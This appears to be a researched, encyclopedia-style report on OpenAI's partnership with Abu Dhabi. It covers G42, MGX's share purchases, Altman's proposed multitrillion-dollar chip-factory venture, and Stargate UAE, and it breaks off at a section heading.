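# Sam Altman's search for Gulf capital and OpenAI's partnership with Abu Dhabi

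## The parties, the October 2023 agreement and MGX's stake in OpenAI

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has worked since October 2023 with Abu Dhabi, the capital and largest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). State-backed firms there build products on OpenAI's models, plan data centres with the company and own some of its shares. Supporters point to the capital, electricity and customers the partnership brings to an American company. Critics object to an unelected government whose main technology group has a history of links to China gaining a share in such a powerful technology.

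### Who owns and chairs what

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the UAE's national security adviser, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president. He chairs two of the three institutions with which OpenAI has dealt most:

- G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that sells cloud computing and AI services. Tahnoon chairs it and Peng Xiao runs it as chief executive.
- Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of state money that invests for a return. The emirate of Abu Dhabi owns it, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs it. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, gave its size as $385 billion.
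- MGX is an investment company for AI and the industries that supply it. A government council on AI set it up in March 2024, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Tahnoon chairs it and Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi runs it.

G42, OpenAI's business partner, and MGX, an OpenAI shareholder, are separate companies but not independent of each other, because a few of the same people are involved in both. Xiao signed the 2023 agreement with OpenAI for G42. He and Al Mubarak also attended the 2025 meeting at which MGX's board endorsed a further purchase of OpenAI shares, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office.

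Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that officials in Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a worldwide race in AI, because they wanted an investment vehicle dedicated to the field. It puts MGX's target at more than $100 billion in assets.

### The agreement of 18 October 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the agreement with Xiao on the sidelines of Gitex Global, a technology fair in Dubai. Cabral reported the signing the same day in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI teams up with Abu Dhabi's G42*. The public terms come from G42's announcement and have two parts.

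Under one part of the agreement, G42 would build services on OpenAI's models for financial services, energy, healthcare and public services, fields in which it already had clients and staff. OpenAI would help G42 develop these services faster. G42 would then integrate them into the existing systems of banks, hospitals or ministries in the UAE and the wider region.

The other part concerns compute, the chips, data centres and electricity on which AI models depend. G42 promised to give priority to OpenAI's "local and regional inferencing on Microsoft Azure data centers". Inference means running a finished model to answer users, which takes computing power for every question. The announcement does not mention training, the process of making the model, which takes much more computing power. Azure is the cloud service of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time, so G42 was offering capacity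 within Microsoft's system rather than a rival to it.

OpenAI gained a local firm with government connections to sell and install its technology, and a promise of data-centre capacity close to its new customers. Nearby data centres shorten delays and can satisfy clients who want their data to stay in the country. G42 gained access to the best-known models of the day, though it already had models of its own. Cabral noted that a G42 unit had helped to launch Jais, an open Arabic and English model, and that a government research centre in Abu Dhabi had produced another family, Falcon. More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but only about 1% of online content is in the language, and a local partner could plausibly help a foreign company serve that market. Altman described the partnership in those terms, speaking of solutions that "resonate with the nuances of the region".

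G42 gave no price, duration or figure for the capacity. It did not call the arrangement exclusive or announce an investment by either company in the other. The document shows that the two companies agreed to work together and in which fields, but not how much money changed hands or how much computing OpenAI used under the agreement.

### MGX buys into OpenAI

MGX first bought shares in OpenAI a year after the October 2023 agreement. In the meantime, Altman had sought Gulf money for a far larger chip-making venture, but MGX acquired its stake in OpenAI through ordinary sales of stock.

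These sales are either primary or secondary. In a primary round, the company issues new shares and keeps the money. In a secondary sale, existing holders, usually employees, sell shares they already own, and the company receives nothing. Press reports often call both "investment", but the distinction matters here because MGX has taken part in both.

| Date | Size | Valuation of OpenAI | Kind | MGX's part |
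|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Primary | One of a dozen or so investors named in the press; sum undisclosed |
| 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | Primary | "Additional major investment"; sum undisclosed |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | About $500 billion | Secondary | One of five named buyers; sum undisclosed |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Primary | One of six co-leads; sum undisclosed |
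| From November 2026 | About $20 billion sought; $15 billion reported by 12 November | $1.25 trillion | Primary | Participant, according to two investors; sum undisclosed |

Two OpenAI deals of $6.6 billion are easy to confuse. In October 2024 investors put that amount into the company, and in October 2025 investors spent the same amount buying shares from existing shareholders. MGX was one of several investors in each deal. Entarabi's *UAE's MGX Invests $6.6 Billion in OpenAI* wrongly credits the whole 2025 purchase to MGX. The valuation is the quickest way to tell which deal a writer means.

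#### The 2024 round

OpenAI announced the first of these deals in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) without naming an investor, an omission Mathews (2024) also noted in *IT’S OFFICIAL*. Bloomberg identified MGX as a backer. Its *OpenAI Raises $6.6 Billion in Funds at $157 Billion Value* (2024) reports that the venture firm Thrive Capital invested $1.3 billion, Microsoft about $750 million, the Japanese group SoftBank $500 million, Tiger Global $350 million, and Altimeter and Coatue about $250 million each, but gives no figure for MGX. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business newsletter, confirmed that MGX's amount was undisclosed.

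The six known sums come to about $3.4 billion, which leaves at most $3.2 billion for MGX and the other investors, including Nvidia, Fidelity and Khosla Ventures. At a valuation of $157 billion, $3.2 billion would buy about 2% of the company. The stake MGX bought in that round must have been smaller than that, probably a good deal smaller.

OpenAI's $157 billion valuation was "post-money", meaning that it included the new cash. An investor who put in $100 million would own about 0.064% of the company ($100 million divided by $157 billion). That percentage shrinks whenever OpenAI issues more shares, so an investor who wants to keep it constant has to keep buying. The 2025 round sold new shares worth 13.3% of the enlarged company ($40 billion of $300 billion), and the March 2026 round sold another 14.3% ($122 billion of $852 billion). If the investor bought nothing more, and leaving aside every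 other issue of shares, the holding would fall to about 0.047%, though its value would have risen to roughly $400 million.

#### The two deals of 2025

MGX invested again in the round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The Abu Dhabi Media Office called this "an additional major investment" but did not give the amount. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that the whole round was $40 billion, and Entarabi, though unreliable on the later sale, gives the same figure.

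The secondary sale followed in October. OpenAI had authorised current and former employees to sell up to $10.3 billion of stock they had held for more than two years, and they sold about two-thirds of that. The buyers were Thrive, SoftBank, the growth investor Dragoneer, the American asset manager T. Rowe Price and MGX, according to Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins US$6.6 Billion Share Sale Of OpenAI*. MGX told CNBC, the American business broadcaster, that it was "pleased to be a core partner to OpenAI".

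A sale of this kind helps a company indirectly, because staff who can turn shares into cash have less reason to leave, but it doesn't pay for chips. Wamda's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale* (2025) makes this point. Wamda also reported that talks between Altman and MGX about an investment had paused in February 2025, and interpreted the October purchase as a sign of "renewed alignment". That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the official record, which shows that MGX joined the primary round earlier in the year, so any pause was short.

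#### The $122 billion round

By March 2026 OpenAI was giving MGX more prominence, listing it as a co-lead of a $122 billion funding round alongside SoftBank, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price (OpenAI, 2026). A lead investor normally helps set the price and terms, and often makes one of the larger investments.

MGX helped to lead only about the last tenth of OpenAI's $122 billion round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, with $35 billion of Amazon's money dependent on OpenAI's going public or reaching a technological milestone. Those commitments total $110 billion, the same figure that MoFo (2026), a law firm that advised SoftBank, gave in February. A week before the round closed, OpenAI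 said that MGX and four other financial investors would co-lead an additional portion of about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). All the investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank shared about $12 billion of the round, equal to 1.4% of OpenAI at the new valuation. More than $3 billion of the round came from individuals who bought through their banks.

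Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM, called the March investment MGX's "fifth follow-on in OpenAI". A follow-on is a purchase by an investor who already holds shares, so a fifth would be MGX's sixth purchase, but the table lists only four up to that date. MGX may count instalments of a single round separately, or it may have bought shares on occasions that nobody announced. WAM did not explain the count, and either explanation would be compatible with what OpenAI has published.

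#### The round of late 2026

OpenAI went back to investors in the autumn of 2026, after postponing a stock market listing that it now plans for 2027. It needs a lot of money to meet its commitments for chips and data centres. These exceeded $665 billion, according to a July report by The Information, a technology news site, cited by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. On 5 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* that OpenAI was negotiating a $30 billion funding round with MGX and BlackRock, the American asset manager.

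Then AI shares fell, and in late October OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from an initial $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Two investors told Reuters that the initial figure was $1.5 trillion. On 30 October the Financial Times reported that the fundraising target had come down from $30 billion to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) relayed that report, which relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

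The same Financial Times report said that investors from the UAE, including MGX, would probably be the largest backers of the round, and that the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. If that is right, the purchase of shares and the supply of data centres had become parts of one deal, which none of the earlier announcements about MGX's investments had suggested. Neither OpenAI nor MGX immediately answered Reuters' questions about it. A few days later Altman was in Abu Dhabi signing four agreements, one of them involving Mubadala, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2 November 2026), though the timing does not prove that he negotiated these agreements and the investment together.

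OpenAI received the first $11 billion on 6 November. SoftBank and MGX took part, two investors said in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). However, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of what Bloomberg's sources said, places Coatue and T. Rowe Price in the first instalment and lists SoftBank and a group of UAE investors as participants in the round as a whole. It is fairly safe to say that MGX is in the round, but less certain how much of the first $11 billion it provided, if any.

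By 12 November the total was $15 billion, according to CNBC, as cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The rest has come slowly, and on 2 December Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had extended the round, still at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

### How much of OpenAI does MGX own?

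Neither MGX nor OpenAI has disclosed how much MGX has invested or what percentage it holds, for any single deal or in total. The ceilings above show only that MGX bought less than 2% of OpenAI in October 2024 and less than 1.4% in March 2026. The entire October 2025 sale, which had five named buyers, amounted to 1.3% of the company. Neither company mentioned a board seat or special voting rights for MGX when announcing these deals, though a shareholder can have influence without either, particularly if its sister company also supplies data centres.

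MGX's money no longer all belongs to Abu Dhabi. In 2026 it closed its first fund open to outside investors, with $49 billion in commitments against a target of $45 billion. Dina listed the contributors as regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds from around the world and other large institutions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists OpenAI among the 14 companies in which the fund has invested. The fund therefore holds some of MGX's OpenAI shares on behalf of these investors, while MGX makes the decisions. How many shares the fund holds, and how many MGX holds on its own account, is also undisclosed. Abu Dhabi may have more control over the stake than financial interest in it.

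### Stakes in the rival laboratories

A person familiar with OpenAI's 2024 funding round told Bloomberg that the company had discouraged investors from backing competitors such as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, or xAI, which Elon Musk founded. MGX has since invested in both companies.

MGX has a large holding in Anthropic. It already owned shares when it co-led a $30 billion funding round at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026. It joined another round, of $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, and bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November. MGX also took part in a $20 billion round for xAI. Varghese describes these investments in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, along with a plan to build up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with Mistral, a French developer that would have priority in using it.

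An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's Anthropic shares showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price on 19 November. MGX has given no such figure for OpenAI, which has no public share price yet. MGX's directors have watched both companies prepare for possible listings, and in October they discussed using some existing holdings to give investors cash before the usual end of a fund's life. The report of that meeting, البيان's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), does not identify the holdings.

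## The chip venture that Altman proposed in 2023 and 2024

Altman's search for Gulf capital began with a plan for a chip company. Within a few months, the plan grew into a proposal for factories, data centres and power supplies around the world. Neither Altman nor any investor announced a contract, and most of what is known comes from people who anonymously described private conversations to reporters.

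### From a chip company to a network of factories

Bloomberg published the first detailed account on 19 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Its sources, cited in Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), said Altman had been travelling to the Middle East to raise money for a chip company code-named Tigris. The company would design AI processors like Google's own tensor processing units. Altman wanted a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's chips, which dominate the field, and a way to reduce the cost of running ChatGPT. He discussed Tigris and a separate plan for a consumer device with SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala, and sought tens of billions of dollars for the two.

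Altman returned to OpenAI within a week and resumed the project. In December, Bloomberg's sources described talks with G42 about raising $8 billion to $10 billion. On 20 January 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger aim, which was to build a global network of fabs, the factories that make chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips and pay other firms to make them, which costs far less than building fabs. Altman feared a chip shortage towards the end of the decade, and because fabs take years to build, he thought the industry had to start at once.

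*OpenAI’s Sam Altman in talks with Middle East backers over chip venture* (2024), a Financial Times report from the same weekend carried in The Irish Times, named Sheikh Tahnoon among the investors and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, as a possible partner. Two people told the Financial Times that OpenAI would be the venture's main customer, but it was unclear whether OpenAI would own it.

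The opening of the Wall Street Journal's 8 February report, carried in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips*, puts the plan's cost at several trillion dollars and attributes a range of $5 trillion to $7 trillion to one person. In March the Financial Times reported that MGX was in early talks to invest, according to The Star's *Abu Dhabi-backed firm in talks to invest in OpenAI chip venture* (2024). MGX was therefore discussing chip factories with Altman about seven months before it first bought OpenAI shares.

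Metz and Mickle's *Behind OpenAI’s Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity*, published in the New York Times on 25 September 2024, gave the fullest account of the plan. Drawing on nine people close to the discussions, it reported that Altman had asked Emirati investors, Asian chipmakers and American officials to join a multitrillion-dollar effort to build data centres as well as fabs. The new fabs would have let Nvidia produce more chips, whereas Tigris was meant to compete with it.

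### How the venture would have worked

The Journal described a partnership of investors, chipmakers, power companies and OpenAI. HITB's *Sam Altman seeking trillions for AI chip fabrication from UAE, others* preserves its wording on the central arrangement, which had four parts:

1. The partners would put up the money to build the fabs, with much of it coming from the Middle East.
2. TSMC or another established manufacturer would run them, since very few companies know how to make advanced chips.
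3. Power companies would join the partnership, because both fabs and data centres need a great deal of electricity.
4. OpenAI would commit to buying a significant share of the chips.

A chipmaker normally pays for a new fab itself and loses money if orders fall short. Under Altman's proposal, outside investors would pay for construction and OpenAI would promise to order the chips. Metz and Mickle report that the UAE's contribution would have lowered manufacturing costs for companies like TSMC. More chips would reach the market, and OpenAI and others would install them in new data centres.

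OpenAI's promise was the weak part of this plan. In 2024 the company was taking in a little over $3 billion a year and spending about $7 billion, while a single fab could cost up to $43 billion. It could pay for the output of dozens of fabs only if its revenue grew enormously or other investors kept covering its losses.

Gulf funds mattered because few others could invest on this scale. According to OODA Loop, the Financial Times noted that the sums were beyond traditional venture capitalists, which led the group to approach states. State funds can wait many years for a return. Tahnoon also chaired the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which had about $800 billion. A person briefed on MGX's plans told the Financial Times that the aim was to create a structure that would put Abu Dhabi "at the centre of this AI strategy".

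The UAE also had spare electricity. American companies were struggling to find enough power for new data centres, so Altman and his colleagues discussed putting some of them in the UAE. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the Emirati minister of state for AI, told the Times in March 2024 that there was a business case for such a deal.

### What $7 trillion would have bought

In its September account the Times reported 36 fabs. At the top price of $43 billion each, they would have cost $1.55 trillion, or 22% of $7 trillion. Alexis Serfaty of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nover, in *Sam Altman’s wish on a $7 trillion star*, that $7 trillion would buy 300 fabs, or about $23 billion each. At that lower price 36 fabs would cost $840 billion, or 12% of the total. At either price, most of the money must have been for data centres, power and other things.

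No published account breaks down the remaining $5.45 trillion or more, but OpenAI's later plans indicate its scale. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers*, cited a price of about $100 billion for a data centre with 2 million chips that would draw five gigawatts, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. The remainder would pay for about 54 such centres, which would draw 270 gigawatts. Alex de Vries, who researches the energy use of computing, calculated that seven of them would use more than 1% of the world's electricity. At the same rate, 54 would use about 8%.

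Adding the cost of fabs to the cost of data centres also counts some money twice. Nover puts the price of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, at about $40,000, so 2 million chips would account for some $80 billion of a $100 billion data centre. Part of that payment would go back to the fabs' owners and help them recover their construction costs, so the partners would never have needed $7 trillion at one time.

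World chip sales in 2023 were $527 billion, so the $1.55 trillion for the fabs alone equaled almost three years of sales, and $7 trillion equaled more than 13. Makers of chip-factory equipment sold about $100 billion of machinery that year. If machinery made up two-thirds of the cost of the 36 fabs, the fabs would have needed about ten years of the world's equipment output at the 2023 rate. More money could not have raised that output quickly. Abu Dhabi could not have paid for the fabs by itself, because all the assets of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority would have covered about half their cost at the top price.

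### Was $7 trillion a fundraising target?

Within about a week of the Journal's report, The Information published a different interpretation of the number. It reported that Altman had privately told people $7 trillion was the total that all participants would need to invest over a period of years, including in land and power for data centres as well as chip manufacturing. For example, the total would include a utility's spending on a power station for the project, even if the utility gave Altman no money.

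The day before the Journal's report, Altman made a similar point on X without giving a figure. He wrote that the world needed more fabs, energy and data centres than people were planning to build, and that OpenAI would try to help. The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet* reproduces the post. On 21 February, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, asked him on stage about the $7 trillion. Altman replied that the "kernel of truth" was the world's need for much more computing power, and added, "We are not in a place where we have numbers yet."

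Reporters in the audience interpreted the exchange differently. Liedtke (2024), in *Sam Altman, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger blown away by AI boom*, wrote that Altman dodged the question. Fierce Electronics treated his answer as a denial and quoted his remark that "you can always find some anonymous source to say something".

Two further sources, both briefed on a conversation at TSMC's headquarters, later told the Times that Altman had said it would take $7 trillion and many years to build the 36 fabs and additional data centres. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the company had ever pursued plans in the trillions and said that such a sum could at most be the amount needed over several decades, according to heise online's *Sam Altman wanted 36 new chip factories from TSMC and others*.

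Altman probably did use the $7 trillion figure, as an estimate of what the whole undertaking would cost many companies over many years. This fits both The Information's account and the TSMC conversation. OpenAI's broader denial is harder to reconcile with the accounts of the nine people who described a multitrillion-dollar effort to the Times. But no published evidence shows that Altman asked the UAE, or any group of investors, for that sum.

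### The reception in Asia

A single anonymous source told the Times that TSMC's executives thought the idea so absurd that they began calling Altman a "podcasting bro". C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, criticised Altman openly at the company's 2024 shareholder meeting. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’* quotes Wei calling him "too aggressive, too aggressive for me to believe".

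TSMC refused because it feared that it could not keep about three dozen new fabs at least 80% busy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC*. A fab costs nearly as much to own half empty as full. Altman may not have been the only customer asking for new fabs. In February 2024 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said unnamed customers wanted three, five or even ten fabs for AI chips, a number he could "hardly believe", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC founder says unnamed customers want 10 new fabs*.

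Demand has since been closer to Altman's expectations than to TSMC's. In June 2026 Wei told reporters that customers wanted so much that TSMC could "only support so much", according to The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices*. The shortage weakens the argument that nobody would have wanted the chips, but it does not show that 36 more fabs would have been profitable, and fabs begun in 2024 might not have been ready in time to relieve it.

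Altman also visited Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. National security concerns about the UAE's relations with China cut those talks short, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Times. In Tokyo in spring 2024, he and his team proposed using decommissioned nuclear plants at Fukushima to supply five gigawatts to data centres, TechSpot reports. According to Meyer's account of the Times report, one Japanese official laughed at the five-gigawatt proposal.

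### Washington's objections to Emirati money in chipmaking

Altman told some potential partners that he could not proceed without the US government's approval, according to a Bloomberg article of 16 February 2024 republished by TechCentral. He met Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, who later said that the volume of chips AI executives wanted was "mind-boggling". OpenAI said it would keep the government informed.

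The venture faced several legal obstacles. A committee led by the US Treasury, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, had been paying closer attention to Gulf funds' ties to China. Since October 2023, companies had also needed an export licence to send certain advanced chips and chipmaking machines to the UAE, so equipping a fab there would have required permission. Altman was considering a new company separate from OpenAI, which raised an antitrust problem because American law bars one person from being a director or officer of two direct competitors.

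Officials also worried that the UAE's role could put a strategic supply of chips under foreign control and give Abu Dhabi too much power in AI, according to a Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*. Some feared that China could gain access to the technology through the UAE, and members of Congress had already raised the issue of G42's Chinese connections. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nover that Washington was eager for new fabs in the United States but would probably be reluctant to accept UAE government involvement in them.

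These objections depended partly on where the fabs would be built. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal, Altman preferred the United States, while heise online's summary of the Times says he sought to build some in the Middle East. Fabs in the United States would have avoided the export rules and created jobs the government was already subsidising, but they would still have had Emirati owners.

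In CSIS's *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*, Jimmy Goodrich opposed the plan on economic grounds too. He argued that it would draw engineers away from chipmakers already short of them and, if it succeeded, could flood the market. He proposed instead a joint American foundry for AI chips, funded by AI companies, chipmakers and the federal government. This kept Altman's central idea, that a committed customer makes a fab less risky, but dropped the Gulf investors. The warning about a glut looks weaker after the shortages of 2026, but those shortages don't weaken the objection about engineers.

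### From factories to data centres

By September 2024, the Times' nine sources said, Altman had reduced the plan to hundreds of billions of dollars and had decided to court the US government by building data centres at home first. OpenAI took a study called "Infrastructure Is Destiny" to a White House meeting that month. Joe Dominguez, who runs the power company Constellation Energy, had heard that Altman wanted five to seven centres of five gigawatts each, and told Bloomberg he did not believe it was feasible.

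Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had set aside its plans for fabs for now because they would be expensive and take years to build, and would focus on designing its own chips.

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI announced the Stargate Project, a company that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its initial equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much MGX would contribute. MGX's stake in Stargate is separate from its shares in OpenAI and gives Abu Dhabi an interest in the data centres themselves. The US government had hesitated over Emirati money in chipmaking but welcomed it in Stargate, and President Trump presented the project at the White House.

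The data centre plans soon grew beyond Stargate's first sites. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's infrastructure, with systems drawing up to 10 gigawatts, Fortune (2025) reported. By that November OpenAI had made more than $1 trillion in computing commitments for the following decade, according to an article excerpted on Slashdot. That money has not all been spent, but one company's commitments equal about a seventh of the original $7 trillion figure. As a total for a whole industry, $7 trillion therefore looks less outlandish than it did in early 2024.

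OpenAI's chip programme is the closest successor to Tigris. The company considered buying a chip business in 2023, according to DCD, a data centre trade publication. In October 2025 it announced an agreement with the American chip company Broadcom to develop and deploy 10 gigawatts of processors designed by OpenAI, with the first due in the second half of 2026. Like Amazon and Google, OpenAI leaves the manufacturing to others. It has the chip designs Altman wanted in 2023 without setting up a separate company, and Gulf investors own a share of those designs only through their OpenAI shares.

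Altman has also carried out much of the plan's demand side. OpenAI has committed to buying very large quantities of chips, Emirati money is helping to pay for data centres, and Stargate UAE has revived the idea of using the UAE's electricity. Neither OpenAI nor MGX has announced any of the 36 fabs. OpenAI therefore still depends on TSMC and a few other manufacturers, which decide how fast the supply of chips can grow, and Altman had set out to end that dependence.

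## The case for the partnership, from the regulatory sandbox to Stargate UAE

Supporters of OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi make three main arguments. The first is that governments write better rules for a technology after watching people use it, and the UAE is willing to go first. The second is that AI needs more money and electricity than American companies can easily find at home, and the Gulf can supply both quickly. The third is that a country that builds its government and industry on American AI is less likely to build them on China's. Altman made the first argument in February 2024, while he was trying to raise money for the chip venture. The other two became prominent in May 2025, when OpenAI announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi.

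### Trying AI out before writing the rules

On 13 February 2024 Altman spoke by video to Al Olama, the Emirati AI minister, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He suggested that the UAE could become the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI and later take the lead on global rules, because it is "very hard to get all the regulatory ideas right in a vacuum" (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*). He wanted a contained way for people to experiment with future technology and see what went right and wrong.

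Many regulators also worry that AI develops faster than the rules for it. ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that the European Union deliberated over its AI Act for more than three years, during which AI models able to handle several kinds of media arrived.

In an ordinary sandbox, a named regulator admits a firm, relaxes particular rules for it and limits the trial, perhaps to a few hundred customers and six months. The regulator then approves the product, changes the rules or stops the trial. Altman's sandbox was a whole country, and press reports of the conversation mention no regulator, no list of rules to relax and no end date. Altman also wanted to find out which rules to write, whereas a financial regulator usually wants to know whether a new product can work safely under existing ones.

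Altman did not propose to try everything out first, though. In the same conversation he again suggested an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as both he and Al Olama had done before. Circuit's *Sam Altman* quotes him asking what auditing and safety measures people would want "before we deploy a super-intelligence". The sandbox argument is much more convincing for everyday uses of AI than for the most powerful systems. If a chatbot gives bad advice about visas, the harm mostly stays in one country and officials can correct it. But no country can contain a trial of a system that people could copy or use against targets abroad, so such a system has to be checked before release.

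#### What came of it

Altman said that if he were the UAE's AI minister for a day, he would host a one-day conference of experts from around the world to discuss how to govern the most powerful systems. "Consider it done; we will do it," Al Olama replied, according to *Dubai* (Abdulla, 2024). It is unclear whether the conference took place.

Two days later Al Olama told Bloomberg that he wanted the UAE to become a centre for testing and regulating AI and would push for it. He said 120,000 people in the country worked in AI or related industries, four times as many as two years earlier. His remarks appear in the World Governments Summit's *UAE Backs Sam Altman's Idea to Turn Itself Into AI Testing Ground*.

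A sandbox of a kind followed, in Dubai rather than Abu Dhabi. The Dubai Future Foundation's Dubai Sandbox invites companies to design and test AI applications in the emirate, and its director is Khalifa Al Qama, according to Arabian Marketer's *AI Retreat*. The foundation says the project builds on Altman's remarks at the summit. But Al Olama had told Altman on stage that Dubai had already started such a venture, so Altman may have publicized the idea rather than originated it. The foundation promotes the sandbox mainly as an attractive place to launch technology, a more commercial purpose than the one Altman described.

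#### Was Altman flattering an investor?

Altman had an obvious reason to praise his hosts, since he was seeking Emirati money for chips at the time. Al Olama opened the session by joking that he was looking to raise $7 trillion, if Altman was interested in joining. Altman answered, "If you figure out how to do it, please let me know."

The argument for trying a technology before regulating it doesn't depend on who is arguing. Altman's conflict of interest matters more for his claim that the UAE in particular was well placed to lead. He said this was true "for a bunch of reasons", but Newman's report does not give any.

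Emirati officials have since supplied some. Mohamed Al Askar runs TAMM, an Abu Dhabi government app that can renew documents and pay the fees without being asked. He told the American news site Axios, in *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026), that the country could be a "haven" for entrepreneurs who want to test AI. The Abu Dhabi Media Office counts more than 100 uses of AI in over 40 of the emirate's government bodies. Axios attributes the speed of adoption partly to a royal family that controls both government and business and can make changes that a democracy could not.

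That control also makes the UAE a poor place to learn from failure. A trial helps other countries only if they hear what went wrong, and the UAE has little free press to report it. Supporters could reply that the company and the regulator would still see the results, and that an agreement could require them to publish failures or allow outside audits. That would be a good reply, but Abu Dhabi announced no such requirement when it signed its latest agreements with OpenAI in November 2026.

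### Money and electricity: Stargate UAE

The most practical argument for the partnership is that OpenAI needs data centres and Abu Dhabi is willing to build them. On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus covering 10 square miles of the emirate, with a capacity of five gigawatts. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the electricity. A week later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster within the campus. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) sets out most of the division of labour:

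- G42 builds the cluster, and its subsidiary Khazna is the developer. G42 also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025).
- OpenAI and Oracle, the American software and cloud company, operate it.
- Nvidia supplies the AI systems, and Cisco the networking and security.
- SoftBank is a partner without a stated task.

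This arrangement spares OpenAI a great deal of upfront spending. The research group Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, estimates that the full gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion and thinks G42 will probably own the chips as well as the buildings. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), puts the cost at $30 billion. OpenAI will presumably pay to use the capacity, but it can spread those payments over years instead of raising the whole sum before any chips are running.

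#### Does the UAE have to invest in America too?

The UAE was also meant to invest in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described "dual investments", one in the Abu Dhabi cluster and the other by the UAE in Stargate's American data centres, where MGX was already an investor. OpenAI gave neither an amount nor a ratio, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Emirati investors must match what G42 spends in Abu Dhabi. The UAE had separately promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but that figure covers the whole economy.

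Press reports have also overstated what UAE residents would get. OpenAI announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which some outlets took to mean that everyone would get a free subscription to an enhanced version. In August 2025 The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that brief negotiations in May about free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, had not led to a final deal.

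#### How far construction has got

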